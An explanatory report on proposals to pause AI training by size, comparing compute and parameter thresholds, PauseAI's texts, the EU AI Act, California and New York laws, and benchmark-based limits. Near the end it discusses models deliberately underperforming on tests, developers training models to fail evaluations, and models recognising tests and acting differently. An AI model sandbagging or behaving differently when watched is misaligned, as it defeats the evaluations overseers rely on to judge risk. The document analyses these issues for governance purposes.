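# Pausing AI by model size: compute thresholds, training-run approval and their practical difficulties

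## What size-based pause rules are and who has proposed them

A size-based rule applies to any AI model whose parameter count, training compute or measured score exceeds a set threshold. Campaigners and researchers have proposed pausing AI with rules that would ban training new models above the threshold, or require official permission to train them. The European Union and two American states have written thresholds into law for a milder purpose, to decide which developers must report on what they build. The pause proposals and the laws are easy to confuse because they use the same terms and, in one case, exactly the same number.

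### Parameters, training data and compute

The models at issue are neural networks, mostly large language models like those behind ChatGPT. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on example data, measuring how far its output is from the correct one, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Parameter count is the most common measure of a model's size. A model that fits on a phone may have one or two billion parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion.

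A language model's training data is mostly text, which software first splits into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of them, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent, partly by fine-tuning it on selected examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts.

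Both stages use computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a chip. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second, the figure on a chip's data sheet, would then be the car's speed. The totals are so large that they are written in laws as powers of ten, which can make thresholds look closer together than they are. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

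For a standard language model, two numbers give a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice that, or 4 FLOP.

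The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers this formula and apply it to a real but unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the parameter count should include only the active ones.

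A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Because both methods estimate the same quantity, a regulator can check a developer's stated N and D against its data-centre records. Both can also be applied to planned figures before training starts.

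### What crossing a threshold can trigger

A rule's threshold is a poor guide to how strict the rule is, because rules differ in what they require above it. A rule may require the developer to report or publish something about the model, require approval before training, or forbid the training outright.

Only approval requirements and bans can act as a pause. A reporting duty costs money and may embarrass a company into dropping a project, but a developer that files its reports can still train whatever it likes. Bans and approval requirements overlap. If a law bans training "unless the developer shows the model is safe", somebody has to judge whether the developer has shown this, so the ban is really an approval requirement with a very strict standard. An approval requirement is in effect a ban if the agency never approves anything.

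Unlike a duty to publish, which can wait until release, a pause has to take effect before the training run begins. There is no model to test at that point, so the rule has to be based on a quantity that the developer can know or forecast.

Mistakes also do more harm under a pause. Pistillo and colleagues support compute thresholds, but as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", because compute tracks danger only roughly. When such a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time to evaluations and paperwork, whereas a ban at the same threshold prevents the developer from building the model at all. The usual case for thresholds in present law is therefore not enough to justify a pause. Proponents must also argue that stopping some harmless models is acceptable, or provide a way to let them through.

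### Proposals for a pause

The idea reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

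GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time, was an obvious reference point but would have made a poor legal threshold. The letter gave no parameter count or FLOP figure, and OpenAI had published neither, so a rival lab could not have established whether its next run would count as "more powerful". The labs kept training anyway. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to report that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, 2 of them above 10^26.

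Later proposals based their limits on compute instead of comparison with GPT-4. In October 2023, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended global limits on compute and a multinational laboratory, which would also set up a way for world leaders to halt AI development quickly. A month later, a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed making training illegal above a "Moratorium Threshold" and having governments regulate it above a lower "Danger Threshold". A stricter draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, according to the institute's *Summary* (2026).

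In some treaty proposals, crossing a compute threshold triggers an audit rather than an automatic pause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the plans published since 2023, recommends a threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

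The campaign group PauseAI has published a more concrete proposal, which it has revised several times. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It set thresholds at two levels. At the lower level, the agency would have to approve new training runs for models "above a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)". PauseAI gives the one billion figure only as an example.

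At the upper level, developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. PauseAI counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, that is, a trillion;
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developer expects its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

Four months later, in the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) kept both numbers but replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. That was about what GPT-4 had scored. The version online in April 2026 (PauseAI, 2026) adds that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system. Because the proposal has kept changing, it helps to give the version's date when quoting it.

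For dense models, PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP would nearly always take effect before its trillion-parameter limit, so the parameter limit would seldom matter. By the formula for training compute, a dense model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after only about 1.7 trillion training tokens. The language models in the Commission's worked examples, all of them small, were trained on 3.3 to 36 trillion tokens. At 36 trillion tokens, a dense model needs only about 46 billion parameters to pass 10^25 FLOP.

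The approval level, given as an illustrative one billion parameters, is far lower than PauseAI's upper compute limit. The Commission takes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model of that size, which is a hundredth of the limit. If an agency applied the one-billion figure literally, it would review models small enough for a phone as well as those at the frontier.

PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, and wants a separate approval before a finished model goes into use. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, whereas PauseAI sets no period. It accepts that making the systems covered by the pause safe may prove impossible, in which case nobody should ever train them. The group wants a global treaty because it does not expect countries or companies to hold back for long while others continue, but it also urges individual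 governments, particularly California's, to act at once.

Proposals to restrict AI development have returned to mainstream politics. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on a September 2026 bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. By November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had put forward their own plans for slowing development. A ban on superintelligence still needs some test for which training runs could produce it, and size is one candidate.

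### Laws that use thresholds without pausing anything

The table sets the 2023 letter and PauseAI's text beside the main laws that use compute thresholds, as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | "More powerful than GPT-4", no number | A voluntary halt of at least six months | Labs did not adopt it |
| PauseAI, lower level | For example, 1 billion parameters | Approval before training | Proposal |
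| PauseAI, upper level (2024 text) | 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's | A ban, unless safety can be guaranteed | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
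| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and model reports, incident reports within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

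The EU's AI Act and PauseAI use the same compute threshold but attach very different consequences to it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider must also notify the Commission, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty arises while the model is still in development. The Commission may well know about a large training run before it ends, but the provider does not need to wait for permission.

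The European threshold is also flexible. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class on other grounds, regardless of its training compute. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission's guidelines set a lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for what counts as a general-purpose model, and providers above it must supply documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. All these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

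President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers in the United States to report on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as the first real-world example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so accounts that present it as current American law are out of date.

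California's legislature then passed SB 1047, whose final version combined the same threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but signed a successor a year later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

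The heavier duties under SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, by default every three months. The report on each new model is due before or at release, after the main training is over, and none of these duties requires a developer to get permission before training starts. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law.

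New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a separate design but ended up close to California's SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and states that the legislature's aim is "more transparency".

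New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules. The act also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

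## Choosing the measure: parameter count or training compute

A pause rule has to use a number that the developer knows before training starts. Parameter count and training compute both meet that condition, and PauseAI's proposal uses both. Parameter count is easier to explain to a legislature, but it leaves out the amount of training data, so two models with the same parameter count can differ in training compute by a factor of hundreds.

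### One billion parameters

Suppose an agency adopted PauseAI's example and required approval for any model above one billion parameters. A student who trains a model just over that size might use 20 billion tokens, since 20 tokens per parameter is a common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of compute. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, the run takes

6 × 10^9 × (20 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

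Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip for AI, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a single H100 would finish the run in 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours. At half the peak, which is more realistic, the run would take nearly three days. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, assume a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. At that price, the three-day run would cost the student about $120.

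A company could train a model of the same size on 9 trillion tokens. That requires 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, 450 times as much as the student's run, and would take the student's chip more than three years. The rule treats both runs alike, but it would not apply to a model with 990 million parameters trained on the same 9 trillion tokens, even though that run requires over 400 times the student's compute.

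Companies train small models this long because a small model costs less to run, so a developer that expects many users can afford to spend more on training to make it better. Meta did this with its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The version with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest model of the previous generation, Llama 2, had 70 billion parameters but was trained on only 1.8 trillion tokens, or 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta used almost the same compute for both, although the Llama 2 model has nearly nine times as many parameters.

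Parameter count has one advantage over training compute. Anyone with a model's file can count its parameters, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the developer trained it on. An inspector could therefore use the count to check a developer's statements about a released model. Even this check is imperfect, because developers can prune a trained model by removing parameters that contribute little. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from an AI developer, cites research in which a significant share of a model's parameters could be removed without any loss of performance.

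### Models with two parameter counts

For many recent models, "the number of parameters" is ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used to process a single token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 384 experts and routes each token to 8 of them. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives a total of 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active.

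Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, so a developer can add experts without adding training compute. A South Korean team did this with A.X K2, increasing the number of experts from 192 in the previous version to 256. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 688 billion parameters, with the active count still at 33 billion. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a 2026 successor to Kimi K2, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones.

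The extra experts improve a model somewhat. Moonshot tested this in small-scale experiments that varied the number of experts while holding the active parameters fixed. A model with 8 experts for every one it activates needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same prediction error as a model with 48 for every one. The total parameter count greatly overstates what such a model can do, and the active count slightly understates it.

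A rule that leaves "parameters" undefined invites disputes over whether to count total or active parameters, which differ by a factor of about 32 for Kimi K2. Using the wrong count can also distort a compute estimate. With Kimi K2's total count, the formula gives 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but the training run took about 3.0 × 10^24.

### PauseAI's limits applied to three models

PauseAI would prohibit any model that exceeds either a trillion parameters or 10^25 FLOP, unless its safety can be guaranteed. The table applies both limits to three open-weight models whose developers published the necessary figures. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, provides the figures for one of them. Meta published the compute total for its model. The other two totals come from the formula, using active parameter counts, and cover only pretraining.

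| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^12 parameters? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |

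PauseAI's text would prohibit Llama 3.1 405B for its training compute and Kimi K2 for its parameter count, while DeepSeek-V3 is within both limits. This is a strange result, because Kimi K2 took slightly less compute to train than DeepSeek-V3 and about a twelfth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K2 exceeds the parameter limit only because it has so many experts. With 16 fewer of its 384 experts, it would have had just under a trillion parameters, and Moonshot's own experiments suggest it would have been hardly any worse.

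PauseAI could close this gap by counting active parameters. But the parameter limit would then have almost no effect, because the compute limit would nearly always apply first, as it does for dense models.

The compute limit treats the two Chinese models alike, but it may not treat them correctly. PauseAI chose its numerical limits to identify models more powerful than GPT-4, and DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, after a training run that cost about $5.6 million. PauseAI's remaining condition, that the developer expects capabilities beyond GPT-4's, might well have covered DeepSeek-V3, but the decision would then have depended on a forecast of the model's ability rather than on either numerical limit.

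### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest case for compute thresholds in 2024. They start from scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute predict text better. Models that predict text better also tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, because people can misuse them for more harmful purposes and will rely on them in more important settings. Each of these links is only approximate, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

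They also favor compute for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training, and has its own reasons to get the estimate right when a run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A compute threshold is also hard to evade. With a given architecture and training method, using less compute to stay below the threshold produces a weaker model, whereas a developer could stay below a threshold based on test scores by training the model to do badly on the test.

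Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, so a threshold at either level exempts most startups and university groups. Their estimates look low, since they imply that DeepSeek-V3 cost about $2.3 million, less than half of what DeepSeek reported, but the order of magnitude is right.

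They rank compute against ten alternatives and call the ranking a first pass. Parameter count does as well as compute on ease of measurement and outside verification, but worse on connection to risk and resistance to evasion. They add that a separate parameter limit provides little extra information, because total compute already implies the parameter count for a given architecture if the developer divides compute sensibly between model size and data. Test scores are more closely connected to risk than compute is, but they require a trained model, so they come too late for a rule that applies before training.

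The claim that outsiders can verify compute has held up less well. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler argued that regulators could build on this, but by April 2026 regulators had not done so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined the EU's AI Act and the revoked American executive order, and reported that no regime had an independent technical way to confirm that a developer's compute figure was accurate or that the developer had disclosed every relevant run.

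Weak verification may be tolerable when developers only have to report their training runs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the SB 1047 veto, argued that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be very unlikely to lie brazenly to the government about it. This is less reassuring under a ban, because an honest developer could not train the model at all. Some proposed bans would also cover much cheaper runs. DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million, yet it exceeds the 10^24 FLOP limit that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed.

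### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, published the best-known attack on compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in July 2024. She concluded that the thresholds then in law were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Much of a model's ability comes from factors that a FLOP count barely reflects. Cleaner data lets a developer reach the same ability with less training. Fine-tuning, access to tools and step-by-step reasoning improve a model with little or no additional training compute, and Hooker cites an estimate that some of these improvements are equivalent to 5 to 20 times the original compute. A FLOP count also doesn't distinguish a model with safety training from one without it. Models that serve many languages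 need more compute than models that serve one, so a single threshold restricts them more, even though supporting more languages doesn't make a model more dangerous.

Hooker's main evidence is a public leaderboard of open models. In about two years, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%, and by 2024 the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. But these comparisons sort models by parameter count, and by the end of the period developers were training small models on far more data. As noted above, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about as much compute to train as the largest Llama 2. The leaderboard is therefore strong evidence against parameter limits but much weaker evidence against compute limits.

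Later models are better evidence for Hooker's argument. In July 2025 Kimi K2 ranked first among open models, and fifth overall, on a leaderboard where users vote on which answer they prefer. It was trained with a twelfth of the compute that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B a year earlier. Better methods had changed what developers could achieve with a given amount of compute, faster than a fixed limit could allow for.

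In a paper replying to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that the measure is crude and may get worse, though they expect any decline to be gradual. Their main complaint is that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about the function thresholds are supposed to have. The two sides disagree mainly about how much should depend on a crude measure.

Cohere's primer points to medicine and aviation, where thresholds such as low birth weight rest on a direct and well-evidenced link to harm. Heim and Koessler instead point to thresholds that only determine what gets closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a fuller risk assessment when a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, but it does not assume that reaching that number makes a platform dangerous.

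### The SB 1047 veto

Governor Newsom used an argument much like Hooker's when he vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate by the cost and computation behind a model or by "the system's actual risks". He thought smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, in which case the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Newsom did not oppose regulation as such, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

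A rule can cover specialised models by setting lower thresholds for particular fields, but experience with this is discouraging. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Hooker noted that one model had already exceeded it sixfold without any clear increase in danger, and that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such thresholds make sense, because researchers have not established scaling laws for biological tools and many more groups can afford to train them.

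On the day of the veto, Newsom also enlisted outside experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which criticized thresholds less harshly than the veto message had. Every threshold is imperfect because it draws a sharp line where risk usually rises continuously, and a useful one has to compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

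Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. SB 53 mostly requires transparency, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to put safeguards in place. Newsom evidently didn't object to every use of a compute threshold, and he may have found the crude measure easier to accept because its consequences were milder.

### Whether the filter argument supports a ban

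Defenders of compute thresholds usually answer critics by describing a two-stage process, in which the threshold selects a small number of models and tests of those models then determine what the developer must do. Without the threshold, Transformer argues, regulators would have to require expensive evaluations of thousands of models that obviously pose no risk, and many startups could not afford them. The threshold limits the burden to a handful of companies, which according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) carry out frontier training runs only once or twice a year. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise calls thresholds "a useful pre-screen" at the training stage, but points out that no existing regime attaches duties to the compute used to run a model after training.

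This is a good argument for a reporting duty. For a ban, only part of it survives.

A threshold can still spare small developers if it is high enough. A ban above 10^25 FLOP would affect only developers that can spend millions of dollars on a single run. The one-billion-parameter limit in the example is far too low, because it would cover a student with $120 to spend.

A ban removes the second stage, in which tests can clear a harmless model that the filter has caught. Heim and Koessler insist on this stage. They would let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and they hold that cruder measures should trigger less definitive requirements. Transformer says it would be "foolish" to let compute alone decide whether a company may deploy a model. A ban on training goes further, because it leaves no model to test. Heim and Koessler's work is therefore weak support for a ban,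 although pause proposals draw on it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), for instance, cites it when calling for limits on training compute.

A ban also makes evasion more attractive. Few companies would redesign a training run just to avoid paperwork, but if the alternative is not training at all, they have a strong reason to assign their best researchers to getting more capability out of a run below the limit. Kimi K2 shows how much such a run can achieve. Newsom's worry about dangerous smaller models is therefore more serious for a pause than it was for SB 1047.

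Pause advocates can also make an argument that does not depend on the filter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concedes that compute is an indirect measure of risk, but argues that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot detect failures that nobody has anticipated. If so, the second stage, testing, is much less valuable than defenders of filters suppose, and losing it matters less. Heim and Koessler concede some of this, writing that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability and that a company, or even the model itself, might deliberately underperform on a test.

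On this view, Hooker's claim that researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear at which scale is a reason for caution about models larger than any yet built, but not for banning models of a kind that people have used for years. The claim therefore supports a limit near or above the frontier rather than one at a billion parameters.

Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Several treaty proposals follow this principle by requiring licensing or monitoring above one threshold and banning training above a higher one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares these proposals, and in all three that specify both thresholds, the ban starts at 100 times the compute of the lower one. One would regulate training from 10^22 FLOP and ban it from 10^24. The other two would regulate it from 10^25 FLOP, where PauseAI's ban would begin, and ban it from 10^27.

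## Limits based on benchmark scores or prediction loss

Parameter count and training compute are stand-ins for a model's ability, which is what pause advocates want to limit. A rule could set its threshold on ability directly, and the three open-weight models compared above show the appeal of doing so. Epoch AI scores Llama 3.1 405B at 127.7, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 at 136.5 and Kimi K2 at 140.4 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Llama took about twelve times as much training compute as either of the others, so a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped the weakest of the three models and allowed the two stronger ones.

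Some AI companies already set capability limits in their own safety policies. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these companies name dangerous capabilities in advance and test their models for them. In one type of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. This measures danger much more directly than a FLOP count does, but it can only be done once there is a working model to test.

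### Forecasting a score before training

A training ban based on scores therefore has to use forecast scores, as PauseAI's proposal does. The proposal's upper limit covered models with capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4" until the 2025 revision replaced that criterion with an expected MMLU score above 86%.

The revision made the condition easier to check, because anyone can run MMLU on a finished model and see whether the forecast was right. "Exceeding GPT-4" is vaguer, because a new model may be better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at law, and because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4. Epoch AI's scores for the March and June 2023 versions differ by four points.

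The MMLU condition would also have covered DeepSeek-V3, which is within PauseAI's limits on parameters and compute. DeepSeek reported an MMLU score of 88.5% for the model, but could only do so after training it. PauseAI does not specify whose forecast counts before training. The developer has the best information but also the strongest motive to forecast a score below the limit.

Researchers have had some success at forecasting benchmark scores, though not in the form a ban would require. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods by backtesting, or applying each method to past data and checking its predictions against later results. Some methods predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict an intermediate measure, such as a rating calculated from users' votes, and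 then predict the score from that.

One of these two-step methods predicted that at the start of 2026, AI agents would solve 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, if developers put little effort into prompts and tools, and 87% with the best available setup. An agency with a limit of 70% would have had to decide which forecast to use. It would also have needed a forecast for a particular training run, whereas a method that starts from the release date gives the same forecast for every frontier model released in the same month.

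### Weaknesses of test scores

Benchmark scores are an uncertain basis for a ban even after the model exists, partly because benchmarks saturate. Once models answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions correctly, further progress no longer shows up in the score.

A limit as low as PauseAI's covers more models as methods improve. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, with a score of 125.8 on Epoch AI's index. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion, had reached about 131. The error ranges overlap, so these scores don't prove that either model is better than GPT-4. Still, a limit at GPT-4's level would by then have restricted models far smaller than those at the frontier.

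If the limit is near today's frontier, benchmark saturation makes it hard to show that a model is below it. AI companies justify their releases partly by arguing that a model's abilities, and so its risks, stay under some level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that we are running out of tests that could support this argument, because a test sets an upper bound only while the model still fails much of it. The post suggests measuring models on unsolved problems. These have no answer key to leak, but nobody knows in advance how hard they are, so they are a poor basis for a legal limit.

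Leaked questions distort scores in the other direction. Many benchmarks are on public websites, and developers collect so much pretraining text from the web that questions and answers end up in it. A model can then repeat answers it has memorised, so a ban could stop a model that is weaker than its score suggests. A company whose model had scored too high could also blame a leak, whether or not there had been one.

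A score also depends on how the tester prompts and equips the model. Epoch AI lists some models with their settings, as in "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)", where the label in brackets shows how much the model could reason before answering. The original Kimi K2 scores 140.4 on the index, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version that reasons at length, scores 145.1. A rule that sets a score limit without specifying the settings lets the developer choose ones that lower the score.

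A ban on models that score above a limit gives developers a reason to seek low scores, whereas they normally want high ones and critics of benchmarks have mostly worried about inflated scores. Heim and Koessler warned that developers could evade such a limit by training a model to fail the test. The model can keep the underlying ability, so an inspector would have to look for it, for example by briefly training the model further to see whether its score jumps.

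Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The audits examined the model's behavior rather than its ability, and cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed that behavior, or in which direction. The audits are evidence that models can recognise tests, but not that models have been hiding abilities.

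Specialists disagree about whether better tests would solve these problems. Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), which discusses how models "perform for the test", recommends that regulators govern through inquiry instead. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role governance plans gave them. PauseAI itself cautions against relying fully on model evaluations.

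### Combining many benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by using many benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the basic formula, there applied to single mathematics questions:

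P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the expected score, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The table shows expected scores for an easy test and a hard one, with a = 1.

| Model's ability (θ) | Easy test (b = 0) | Hard test (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
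| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

A model of ability 4 and one of ability 6 get nearly the same score on the easy test, but their scores are 38 points apart on the hard test. To build the index, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Not every model has to take every test, as long as there is enough overlap to link the tests. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used the same approach, with some benchmarks of its own, when it evaluated its model Claude Mythos Preview.

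A limit on such an index could stay in use as individual benchmarks were replaced. It would also be harder to evade than a limit on one test, since a developer would have to lower a model's score on many tests at once. But the index is imprecise. Epoch AI's error range for the original GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, a spread of 18 points, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 and its o3 of April 2025. Recent models have been tested on more of the hard benchmarks, and their ranges are narrower, such as 149 to 157 for GPT-5.2. If a limit fell inside that range, a regulator could not say with confidence whether GPT-5.2 was over it.

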